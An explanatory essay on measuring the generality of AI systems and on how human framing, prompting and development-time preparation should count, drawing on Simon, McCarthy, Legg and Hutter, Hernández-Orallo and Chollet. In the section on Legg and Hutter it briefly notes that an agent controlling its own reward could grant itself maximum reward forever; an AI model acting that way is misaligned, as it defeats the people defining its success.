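# Measuring the generality of intelligence when people frame the problems

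## General and narrow intelligence, and the human work behind a solved problem

In artificial intelligence (AI), generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. A system with narrow intelligence handles one task or a few closely related ones, while a system with general intelligence handles many different kinds of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose range would roughly match a human's, although definitions differ considerably.

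Chess is the standard example of the difference between narrow and general intelligence. A good chess program beats every living grandmaster but can do nothing else, not even teach a child the rules or play draughts on the same board. A grandmaster can do both, and can also find the way home and negotiate a price.

However, the program's victory depended on a great deal of human work. People chose chess as the task, described the board in a form that a computer can store, listed the legal moves and defined a win. It is harder to say how such help should count for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They handle an enormous variety of tasks, but people still choose much of what they work on and often prepare the form in which they receive it.

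### Degrees of generality

Many systems fall between the chess program and the grandmaster. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) place them on a scale from G.0 to G.5. A G.1 system masters a single task, such as one game, and cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related task. G.2 covers a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games, G.3 covers several domains that call on different abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework (2023) had only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to treating generality as a yes-or-no property.

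Humans are an awkward choice for the top of the scale. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. People learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, and few can multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads. But a person's range, though limited, is still vastly wider than the chess program's. "General" is best read as "more general than", relative to some collection of tasks.

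The DeepMind framework rates performance, meaning how well a system does a given task, separately from generality. It compares systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of them, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were broad but only "Emerging", meaning they performed about as well as an unskilled person.

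Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without human direction, is a separate property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it from A.0 to A.5, and two of their ratings show that a more general system can be less autonomous. AlphaGo gets A.3 for autonomy, because it picks its moves without supervision, and G.1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, is rated higher for generality, at G.3, but gets A.2 for autonomy because a person has to start each task and verify the output.

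The scales overlap. The same paper describes more general agents as able to set and pursue their own objectives across domains, which sounds a lot like autonomy. It puts the ability to interpret an underspecified objective on another scale, goal complexity. Somebody has to do the work of making sense of a vague task, and it is not obvious which scale that work belongs on.

### From a situation to a solved problem

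An old river-crossing puzzle is small enough to show all the human work behind a solved problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals stand on the left bank with a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. How do all six get across?

The first step is problem selection, in which someone decides that this puzzle is worth solving. Someone then has to choose a representation. Three numbers are enough: the missionaries on the left bank, the cannibals on the left bank, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the boat is there. The start is (3, 3, 1) and the goal is (0, 0, 0). Of the 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, 20 are states in which no missionary gets eaten. The representation leaves out everything else, including the width of the river and whether anyone can swim.

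The solver then needs a set of permitted moves. Here there are five possible boatloads: one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals, or one of each. It also needs a test for success, which is whether all three numbers have reached zero. Problem framing means fixing the representation, the moves and the test. The search can begin only after this framing. It tries one crossing after another and backs out of dead ends, and a computer completes it almost at once (the shortest solution takes eleven crossings). The next step is to check the answer by replaying the crossings against the rules. With a real river, somebody would also have to see whether the plan worked.

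Early AI programs searched for solutions to problems that people had framed. The best-known case is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague began in the late 1950s. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what the program required before it could start: a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing states, operators that change one state into another, a set of differences between states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. The program was general in that it could apply one search method to many puzzles, provided that a person had prepared each puzzle in this way.

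Simon's paper is also the classic source for the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of these features:

- a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it;
- a problem space, meaning a representation that covers the start, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way;
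- a representation of the moves, both those that the rules allow and those that a solver might merely consider;
- a place in one or more problem spaces for any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem;
- where the solver acts on the outside world, a fully accurate account of what each action will do;
- practicable amounts of computation and search for all of the above.

An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of these. Simon's example is an architect designing a house from scratch. The client supplies a family size and a budget, but neither is a test for a finished design. No list of possible materials is complete (Simon mentions ice and camel hides). Drawings and models predict the real building imperfectly, which is why Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. According to a course text from MIT OpenCourseWare, solutions to such problems are better or worse rather than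 strictly correct or incorrect, by criteria that a group such as the stakeholders has to agree on.

The boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and chess has features of both. Every position has a best move in principle, but machines can compute it only in simple positions, so a program maximises an approximate score instead and then has to deal with whatever the opponent does. Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", over a single move, and ill structured over a whole game. Chess programs were weak in 1973 and are superhuman today, but they still work from approximations. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, credits the success of computer chess to framing: some people had expected that winning would require general intelligence, and then programmers reduced the game to traversing a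 tree of moves and countermoves, for which methods already existed.

Simon considered this normal. He thought problems start out ill structured and become well structured while someone prepares them for a solver, and that a machine could do the preparing too. He granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into the structuring and only a fraction into solving the structured problem, but he denied that all the real work lies in the structuring. If it did, he and Newell argued, only the first in a series of tasks of the same kind would be a problem for a person, since the representation would be ready for the rest. Chess is a counterexample, because people who already know the rules still lose games.

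### The mutilated checkerboard

Solving some problems, though, depends almost entirely on how they are framed. The philosopher Max Black posed the best-known example in 1946. An ordinary checkerboard has 64 squares, and cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62. If each domino covers two adjacent squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining board?

Since 31 × 2 = 62, a solution looks possible, and the obvious approach is to start laying dominoes. Roitblat notes that a full checkerboard has over 12 million complete arrangements, which gives some idea of the size of the search. On the mutilated board, every attempt ends with squares that no domino can cover, and one failure doesn't rule out that a different start would have worked. A computer could check every possibility on a small board, but it would have to start again for a larger one.

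If the squares are coloured alternately black and red, diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting off two red corners leaves 32 black squares and 30 red ones. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, which makes the covering impossible. The argument takes a few seconds and works for any board with an even number n of squares along each side, because the cut leaves n²/2 squares of one colour and n²/2 − 2 of the other.

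In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, John McCarthy (1964), one of the founders of AI, observed that the puzzle's impossibility is easy to state in formal logic, but that the usual proof by parity and counting does not readily translate into it. He conjectured that programs for automatic proof would find the problem very difficult. Mathematicians later proved him right about one standard method, resolution, by showing that the number of steps it needs on his formulation grows exponentially with the size of the board. The difficulty disappears if a person reframes the problem by telling the computer to treat the squares as points and join neighbouring squares with lines. Well-known algorithms for pairing up points can then solve it quickly, without using the squares' colours.

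The question concerns squares and dominoes and does not mention colour. People usually see the puzzle on a board that is already coloured, so whoever poses it has given away part of the answer. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) later defined a solution as creative if it uses concepts missing from both the problem statement and the general knowledge around it. McCarthy deliberately applied the word "creative" to the solution and not the solver, which suits a logical treatment but does not address who deserves credit.

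Suppose a person supplies the colouring and tells a machine to count the squares of each colour. The machine reports 32 and 30, compares them and prints "impossible". The answer is correct, so a test that scored only the answer would give the machine full marks. Most people would still say that the person solved the puzzle.

The verdict is harder to reach if the person writes a program that colours the squares of any board entered and counts each colour. The program will answer correctly, without further help, for every board with two squares of the same colour missing, including boards its author never considered. But it relies entirely on the one idea its author put into it. Suppose someone removes the two squares next to a corner of a full board, which share a colour, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, leaving the corner itself in place. Thirty squares of each colour remain,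 so the program does not rule out a tiling. But the corner square has lost both its neighbours, so no domino can cover it. A child would spot this, but the program can't detect it until somebody adds another idea.

### When people help, and how far the help carries

In the first of these cases, the person helped while the machine was working on the puzzle, and in the second, the person finished before the machine was given any particular board. Use-time help is human work on the task at hand, such as a hint to colour the squares. Development-time help is human work done before a system is given a task, such as collecting the text on which a language model trains.

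People can do extensive work in both the development and the use of a model. Roitblat lists what people contribute when a language model solves a problem, and most of it comes during development: the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, and the feedback from human raters. The prompt, the text a user gives the model, comes during use. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, names a dozen decisions as the minimum for building a machine-learning system, and estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty and sometimes several hundred. He regards choosing a prompt template as another such decision. When models adapt to new tasks through prompting, he writes, "The human has been moved, not removed." That is true, but the move changes who must be present for the next task.

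Help also differs in the range of tasks it serves. General help serves many different tasks, as when a broad collection of training text contributes to translation, programming and legal summaries. Task-specific help serves one task or one narrow family of tasks, and people must supply new help for the next, because a prompt refined for medical diagnosis, for example, is of no use for planning a bridge.

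Whether help is general or specific is a separate question from whether it is given during development or during use. For example, a programmer who writes a formula for scoring chess positions helps during development, but the formula is good only for chess. A user who tells a model to check its work is helping during use, with advice that would suit almost any task. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the training of a language model is mostly general and a prompt is mostly specific.

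Readers of published results can easily overlook the help that people give a model when they use it. Roitblat cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues that compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of two groups of physicians. Only one group had access to the model. The researchers mention later in their paper that they spent considerable time developing the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the difference between the groups was the quality of the prompt. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the physicians also had to decide how far to trust the model's advice. He is right, however, that "standalone" is an odd word for a system that people had prepared so much for this particular task.

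There are three main views on whether a system is less general when people frame the problems it solves. The first takes generality to be the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of who prepared them. The second counts only the skill left after subtracting human preparation. The third requires a general system to do the whole job, including the framing. Roitblat, among others, holds this third view, and he calls the part that people supply "anthropogenic debt".

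## First view: generality is the range of tasks a system can do

The program that colours any checkerboard and counts the squares can settle some boards but not others. On the first view, its generality depends only on which boards it can settle, not on who thought of the colouring.

People already judge one another in this way. A patient choosing a surgeon asks which operations the surgeon performs well, and doesn't count the surgeon's training against them. The same goes for a hospital that buys diagnostic software or a government that worries about misuse, since a capability does as much good or harm no matter who put it there. What a system does next also depends on how it works now. If two systems would respond identically to every possible input, they will succeed and fail at the same tasks, even if engineers wrote one line by line and the other learned everything from examples.

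Judging a system by what it can do is also more practical. Anyone with access to a system can test it, but its history is often secret, and researchers have no agreed unit for adding up training text, design decisions and advice. For a human, the sum would have to include evolution and upbringing.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, turned this view into mathematics. They took definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is whatever is under test, and the environment is whatever it has to deal with, from noughts and crosses to a whole world. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's intelligence, written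 Υ (upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule. For every possible history of observations, rewards and actions, the rule gives the probability of each next action.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule for the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can generate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
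- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

Since E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data should be preferred. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

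The weights shrink quickly as programs get longer. Full reward in an environment with a 3-bit program adds 1/8 to an agent's score, while full reward with a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a high reward in the chess environment. But if the shortest program for chess took, say, 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹. Deep Blue would achieve little in other environments, so Legg and Hutter conclude that its score would be very low. They contrast it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, takes the action with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. This learner plays nothing well, but it would learn something in almost every environment.

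### What becomes of human help

The formula does not measure how much help an agent received during development. It defines an agent only as a rule that maps histories to actions, and Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open how the agent produces those actions. Built-in knowledge can even raise the score, because an agent that already knows an environment may collect reward from the first turn, while a learner spends its early turns finding out what earns reward.

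How much a programmer's help raises the score depends on how widely the help applies. Improving an agent's chess improves one term of the sum, which has almost no weight. Designing a better general learning procedure improves a vast number of terms, so general help raises the score far more than task-specific help, although neither appears as help in the formula. However, Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, a set of research notes on generality, observes that a few tasks hold most of the total weight. A developer who knew which environments were simplest, meaning those with the shortest programs, could raise the score a great deal by preparing an agent for only those few.

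The formula includes only an agent and an environment, so a person who helps during use must be counted as part of one or the other. Suppose someone advises a machine to colour the squares of the mutilated checkerboard. If the adviser is part of the environment, the advice is one more observation, and the machine gets credit for using it. But the board with an adviser is a different environment from the board alone, with a different shortest program, so success in the first is not success in the second. If the adviser is part of the agent, the score describes the machine and adviser together. A tester may choose either, but may not credit the machine alone with a result that it obtained only with advice.

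Any environment that includes a person has practically no weight on this measure, because a program that could imitate a human adviser would be enormously long. Most of what language models do involves people, so it would count for almost nothing.

Every problem also reaches the agent partly framed. In Legg and Hutter's illustrations, the agent can go left, right, forwards or backwards, and the environment might send "warm" with a reward of 1 or "roasting" with a reward of 0. The form of the input, the permitted moves and the test for success are all set before the agent acts. People had to prepare much the same things for the General Problem Solver.

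Legg and Hutter supply the reward from outside the agent because an agent with a built-in goal could pursue only that goal, and an agent that had to read its goal in words would need language, which would exclude dogs and cats. They grant that a reward is an interpretation of what has happened in the environment, and that a more accurate model would assign this interpretation to a separate goal system. But they don't give the agent complete control of the interpretation, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, so someone or something else has to define success.

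The agent still has a good deal of framing to do, because its observations arrive as bare symbols and it has to work out which ones matter. For example, an environment might list the coordinates of the squares on one mutilated board after another, each larger than the last, and give a reward for saying correctly whether dominoes can cover it. Over time, an agent could do well only by using something like the colouring argument. The formula would credit the agent whether it discovered the argument or its designers had built it in. The formula therefore doesn't measure vertical generality, the third view's term for the share of a task's thinking that a system does without help.

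### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. A standard theorem shows that, for any two reference machines, the values of K differ by at most a constant that is the same for every environment. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits in K changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

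Suppose one agent earns full reward in environment X and nothing elsewhere, while another earns full reward in environment Y and nothing elsewhere. On a machine where X takes 10 bits and Y takes 30, the first agent scores about a million times as much as the second. On a machine whose basic instructions suit Y, the lengths might be 30 and 10, which would reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this weakness and suggest allowing only simple reference machines. They expect the choice of machine to matter little for agents that cope with many environments of varying complexity. Hernández-Orallo likewise finds that the dependence on the machine is worst for systems with limited capabilities, which include most of the systems that anyone could build and test.

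Giving every possibility the same weight would not be neutral either. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, if all possible outcomes are equally likely, no method does better on average than any other, so nothing could be generally intelligent. Hernández-Orallo replies that outcomes in the real world are not equally likely, because the world contains physical laws and other agents that do not behave randomly. A measure of range therefore needs some preference among problems. Whoever chooses the reference machine decides which problems count as simple, so the definition of range includes human framing.

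Nobody can run the test exactly as Legg and Hutter define it, because no program can compute K in every case. They propose replacing K with a measure of complexity that also takes running time into account.

### Equal totals, unequal generality

A sum of rewards mixes two things: how difficult the tasks are that an agent can do, and how evenly it does the easier ones. Hernández-Orallo separates them. He gives each task a difficulty h, and counts the task as accomplished if the agent's expected result reaches some threshold, such as being right at least 70% of the time. Then ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent accomplishes. Plotted against h, it forms a curve, from which he calculates four quantities:

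- capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, which is the area under the curve;
- the first moment, m = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, which is larger when the successes lie at higher difficulties;
- spread, z = √(2m − Ψ²);
- generality, γ = 1/z.

An agent that does everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it has m = Ψ²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Any other pattern of success with the same capability has a larger moment, and so more spread and less generality.

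Take 80 tasks, ten in each of eight bands of difficulty from 0–1 to 7–8. Each of these three agents solves 40 of them:

| Agent | Tasks solved in each band, easiest first | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C | 10, 10, 9, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.85 |

For A, m is 8, so 2m − Ψ² = 16 − 16 = 0. For B, m is 16, so 2m − Ψ² = 32 − 16 = 16, and the square root is 4. The two agents would get the same average score. B solves some of the hardest tasks, which A never does, but it also fails half of the trivial ones, and a task's difficulty doesn't help predict whether B will solve it. C's success rate falls gradually as tasks get harder, as people's usually does.

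"Generality" here means how few gaps an agent leaves among the tasks up to the difficulty it can handle. An agent that could do all of the very easiest tasks and nothing harder would therefore be perfectly general. Describing an agent's range in the ordinary sense also requires its capability, which measures how difficult a task it can do.

The metric also takes the collection of tasks as given. Hernández-Orallo applied it to the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. The winner, Zappa, won every match except for a draw with Fute, which lost every other match and finished last. Zappa had the highest capability, 10.12, but a generality of only 0.28, while another program, Junior, had a capability of 7.00 and a generality of 1.10. The generality scores describe how evenly the programs performed within a set of tasks that consisted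 entirely of chess, and none of the programs was general in any ordinary sense.

### When reframing changes the difficulty

This metric depends entirely on the difficulty ratings, and reframing a task can change them. In a footnote, Hernández-Orallo writes that changing the threshold for success changes a task's difficulty and is "actually like having another task". It seems that a reframed task should also be treated as another task. For example, the mutilated checkerboard problem is easier when the squares are coloured and the solver is advised to count each colour than when the board is blank.

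The same behavior can produce different capability and generality scores, depending on how the tester records reframed tasks. Suppose people reframe the ten hardest tasks in the example so that agent A can solve them. If the tester leaves these tasks at their old difficulty, A's capability rises from 4 to 5 and its generality drops from infinity to 0.41, because there is a gap between its easy successes and its hard ones. If the tester instead enters the reframed versions as new tasks in the easiest band and keeps the originals as unsolved, A's capability stays at 4 and its generality stays infinite.

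The one merit of leaving the ratings alone is that isolated help shows up as an isolated bump in the curve. But if people reframed every task A could not do, they would fill in the whole curve. A would then have a capability of 8 and infinite generality, even though its helpers would be doing the difficult part of half the tasks.

Hernández-Orallo considers, as one option, deriving difficulty from the task itself by using the length of the shortest solution. The checkerboard puzzle would then count as fairly easy because the colouring argument is short, although people and programs that lack the idea find it very hard. This rating assumes the best framing, so it doesn't change when someone supplies that framing and removes most of the work. Difficulty could instead be based on how well people do on the task, but then it would depend on whether they saw a coloured board or a blank one.

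The same definition of difficulty does supply a good argument for the first view. There are about 2^h possible solutions with a length of h bits. Hernández-Orallo calculates that a system that learned nothing, and stored a separate solution for every task up to difficulty Ψ, would need at least (Ψ − 1) × 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits. That is about 5 megabytes for a difficulty of 20, 11 terabytes for 40, and 17 million terabytes for 60, even though a 60-bit solution is shorter than eight characters of ordinary text. No developer could prepare a system for all those tasks one by one. A system that covered them would have to learn, or at least reuse parts of its solutions, so sufficient breadth is evidence that a system did not rely on task-specific help.

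The calculation assumes that the solutions have nothing in common and that the test could draw on any task. Real tests draw on far fewer tasks, and developers know roughly what is in them. Hernández-Orallo notes that AI systems can specialise in a test that uses only one kind of task, as they have with IQ tests. This weakness leads to François Chollet's criticism, central to the second view, that preparation can produce a high score.

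### Human help on the scales of breadth

Published scales of breadth are cruder than either formula but treat human help similarly. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework deducts nothing for preparation, so it rates AlphaGo a Virtuoso at Go regardless of how much its developers put into it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale has no deduction either. Help during use can lower a system's rating only on their other scales, such as autonomy, so ChatGPT-3.5's generality rating alone doesn't indicate how much help it needs.

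Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to stop asking whether language models are intelligent and to measure generality instead. One of their reasons is that a model with a higher score on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of abstract puzzles, does not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

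E(M) = 𝔼[f(t)], where t is a task drawn from the distribution Q.

Here f(t) is the model's performance on the task, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability that each task comes up. The definition has no term for human help. In the accompanying example, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that fails at polo. Another optimises for all three games and builds a robot that can play them all. The second robot is more general, but only because its engineer chose a better list of games.

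Dhar and colleagues also show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks give roughly ten times the precision of one. This holds only if the tasks are a fair sample of Q. If testers leave out the tasks that nobody has put into testable form, adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise only for the narrower set of tasks that remains.

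They agree with Hernández-Orallo that the curve over difficulty matters and not just the average, but they calculate spread differently, by adding up the squared distances between the difficulty of each success and the average difficulty of all successes. By that formula, a system that does everything up to difficulty 4 has a generality of about 0.43, while one that does everything up to difficulty 8 has only about 0.15. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, so the formula cannot be a correct measure of breadth.

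### The objection that no intelligence is general

All of these measures assume that some things really are more general than others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* challenges this assumption through its standard example, the human being. Magnus Carlsen seems extremely good at chess because people compare him with other people, but he is bad at it compared with programs that are no longer difficult to write. The paper argues that people miss such limits because they define generality by what humans do and then find that humans are general. It also cites the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a system with finite resources cannot do well at everything, and that one that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. The paper favors measuring how fast a system learns useful new tasks instead.

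An older essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, connects this objection with framing. People can solve many problems that come in formats suited to human learning, but they would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated computing machine will do. If so, humans look general partly because they choose the problems and prepare them for one another. One commenter replied that random machines are an unfair test, since nothing with limited computing power could predict them. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't affect the point about formats.

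The essay also has a toy model of why specialists might win. Suppose that social, spatial and scientific intelligence each run from 0 to 100, and that a system's power is the product of the three. A system with scores of (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, one with (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and one with (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If all three systems took the same effort to build, the specialist would be the best choice. The result depends entirely on this assumption of equal effort, and the essay gives only reasons why it might be true. The essay's other evidence was that AI had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general ones. That was reasonable when the essay appeared, in 2014 or earlier, but large language models have since made it out of date.

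Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful objection. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but argue that any single number for it would be arbitrary. Someone could list every type of task, assign weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally plausible weights could give a very different figure. Legg and Hutter's formula supports this objection, since it uses one such set of weights, which changes with the choice of reference machine.

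Their account also limits what a single result can prove. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A language model's high score on an IQ test is also weak evidence of its other abilities, because the test may not indicate the same things about machines as it does about humans.

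### Generality in degrees

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk posted replies to the claim that human intelligence is not general. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argued that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper responds that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The paper's argument is stronger, because even a very simple computer can run any program if it has unlimited time and memory, so what a system could do in principle does not distinguish a general intelligence from a simple computer.

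The first view does not need such a strong claim. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that human intelligence is not universal and that no mature formal theory of generality exists. It claims only that generality comes in degrees. For example, a variant of the method behind AlphaGo later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. It still couldn't drive to the shop for milk, but it was more general than Deep Blue.

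Most of the objections don't undermine such comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. The choice of weights matters when each side can do many things that the other cannot. For example, a language model can summarise a contract in forty languages and a taxi driver can change a tyre, and which has the wider range depends on how one counts tasks. Someone who holds the first view can leave such cases undecided and still say that both are more general than Deep Blue.

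The page's main example of human generality is that humans fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, although they evolved to do neither. This example is less convincing, because people do both inside machines that no one person could have designed and built alone. Large groups of people with tools, schools and libraries have this range of abilities, and a single human has it only with a lot of their help. Here too, the size of the range depends on what we count as part of the agent.

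Measuring speed of learning instead of range would not avoid these problems. A system that learned new card games in seconds but could learn nothing else would be fast and narrow, so a measure of speed still needs a range of tasks. The paper on specialization limits the range to tasks that have "utility", which it leaves undefined. It also unfairly criticizes Legg and Hutter for stressing ability at the expense of adaptability. Their agent has to learn what each environment rewards, and they describe their test as highly dynamic for that reason. However, their formula cannot separate the skills an agent learned during the test from those it already had.

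AlphaGo could play only Go. The method behind it was broader, but people had to set it up for each new game. The If Anyone Builds It page recommends judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. It gives the example of two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware shop, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on those three routes, so a test of only those routes would rate her at least as highly as Beth. To find out which of them can get around the town, a tester has to send both to an address that neither has prepared for.

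## Second view: human preparation must be subtracted from the score

A score, like Alice's times on her memorised routes, measures how well a system does a task but not how much preparation went into it. On the second view, people's preparation must be subtracted from the score before the score can count as evidence of general intelligence.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the view its best-known form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task by giving a system training data or priors, which are the knowledge or structure it has before any exposure to the task.

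Engineers can give a program skill by building in priors. For example, an engineer reads a question from an IQ test, works out the method and writes it down as a program. The program answers correctly, but the engineer did the thinking, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry a proof. Programmers have been doing this since the 1960s, when a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests.

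Skill gained from data looks more like learning. But a program could play a video game using a huge table that lists situations with a good action for each. In any new situation, it would look up the nearest one and copy its action. With enough entries, it could master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data, yet it would be no better than before at handling anything unlike its entries. Chollet thought that the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

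Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be used to learn other things. A chess program did not acquire its skill that way. Chollet uses this point to answer the common complaint that critics deny a task needs intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. In his view, producing the program's skill did take intelligence, but that intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the program.

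### New to the system, or new to its developers as well

Researchers usually test for generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, by giving a system examples that were not in its training data. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization because it depends only on what the system has encountered. Developer-aware generalization is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Suppose a programmer studies a thousand photographs and writes rules for recognising cats. Every photograph is new to the program, including those thousand, but only photographs the programmer hasn't seen can test developer-aware generalization.

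Chollet also grades generalization by how far the new situations lie from the old:

- With no generalization, nothing about the task is uncertain. A program that has worked through every possible game of noughts and crosses is an example.
- Local generalization, or robustness, covers new examples of a known task, as when a program that has trained on pictures of cats and dogs sorts new ones.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
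- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything earlier. Chollet's only examples in 2019 were humans and possibly some other animals.

Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the tasks of human life, which is a much stricter use than range alone. For example, the program that colours any checkerboard and counts the squares of each colour doesn't generalize at all by his standard, because when the counts differ, a proof guarantees the answer and leaves no uncertainty.

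He also does not think a longer list of tasks solves the problem. If developers know the list, they can prepare for every item, and the test still measures skills that may come from their preparation.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner is given situations from a task, responds and gets feedback. It then outputs a "skill program", a frozen copy of what it can now do, and the test scores only that program. With a chess-playing neural network, the skill program is the finished player and the learner is the training procedure, so a test of how well the player plays measures its skill rather than the intelligence of the procedure that produced it.

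For a learner that has to reach a set level of skill, the formula is

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], where the sum is over every curriculum C that brings the learner to that level.

The terms have these meanings:

- The scope is the set of tasks on which the comparison takes place.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that someone places on reaching it. Tasks of no interest to people can have a value of zero.
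- A curriculum is one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. Failed curricula add nothing, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.
- GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is missing even from the untrained learner and the simplest program that was perfect in training, taken together.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner contains at the start.
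- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the learner receives during training.

Chollet measures these shares with the same quantity that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest solution S, and H(S | X) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X as an input. If L₀ is the untrained learner and R is the simplest program that was perfect in training, then

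GD = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S) and P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S).

Experience is a sum over the training steps, again divided by H(S). Each step adds H(S | L) − H(S | L, d), where L is the learner at that moment and d is the data it receives.

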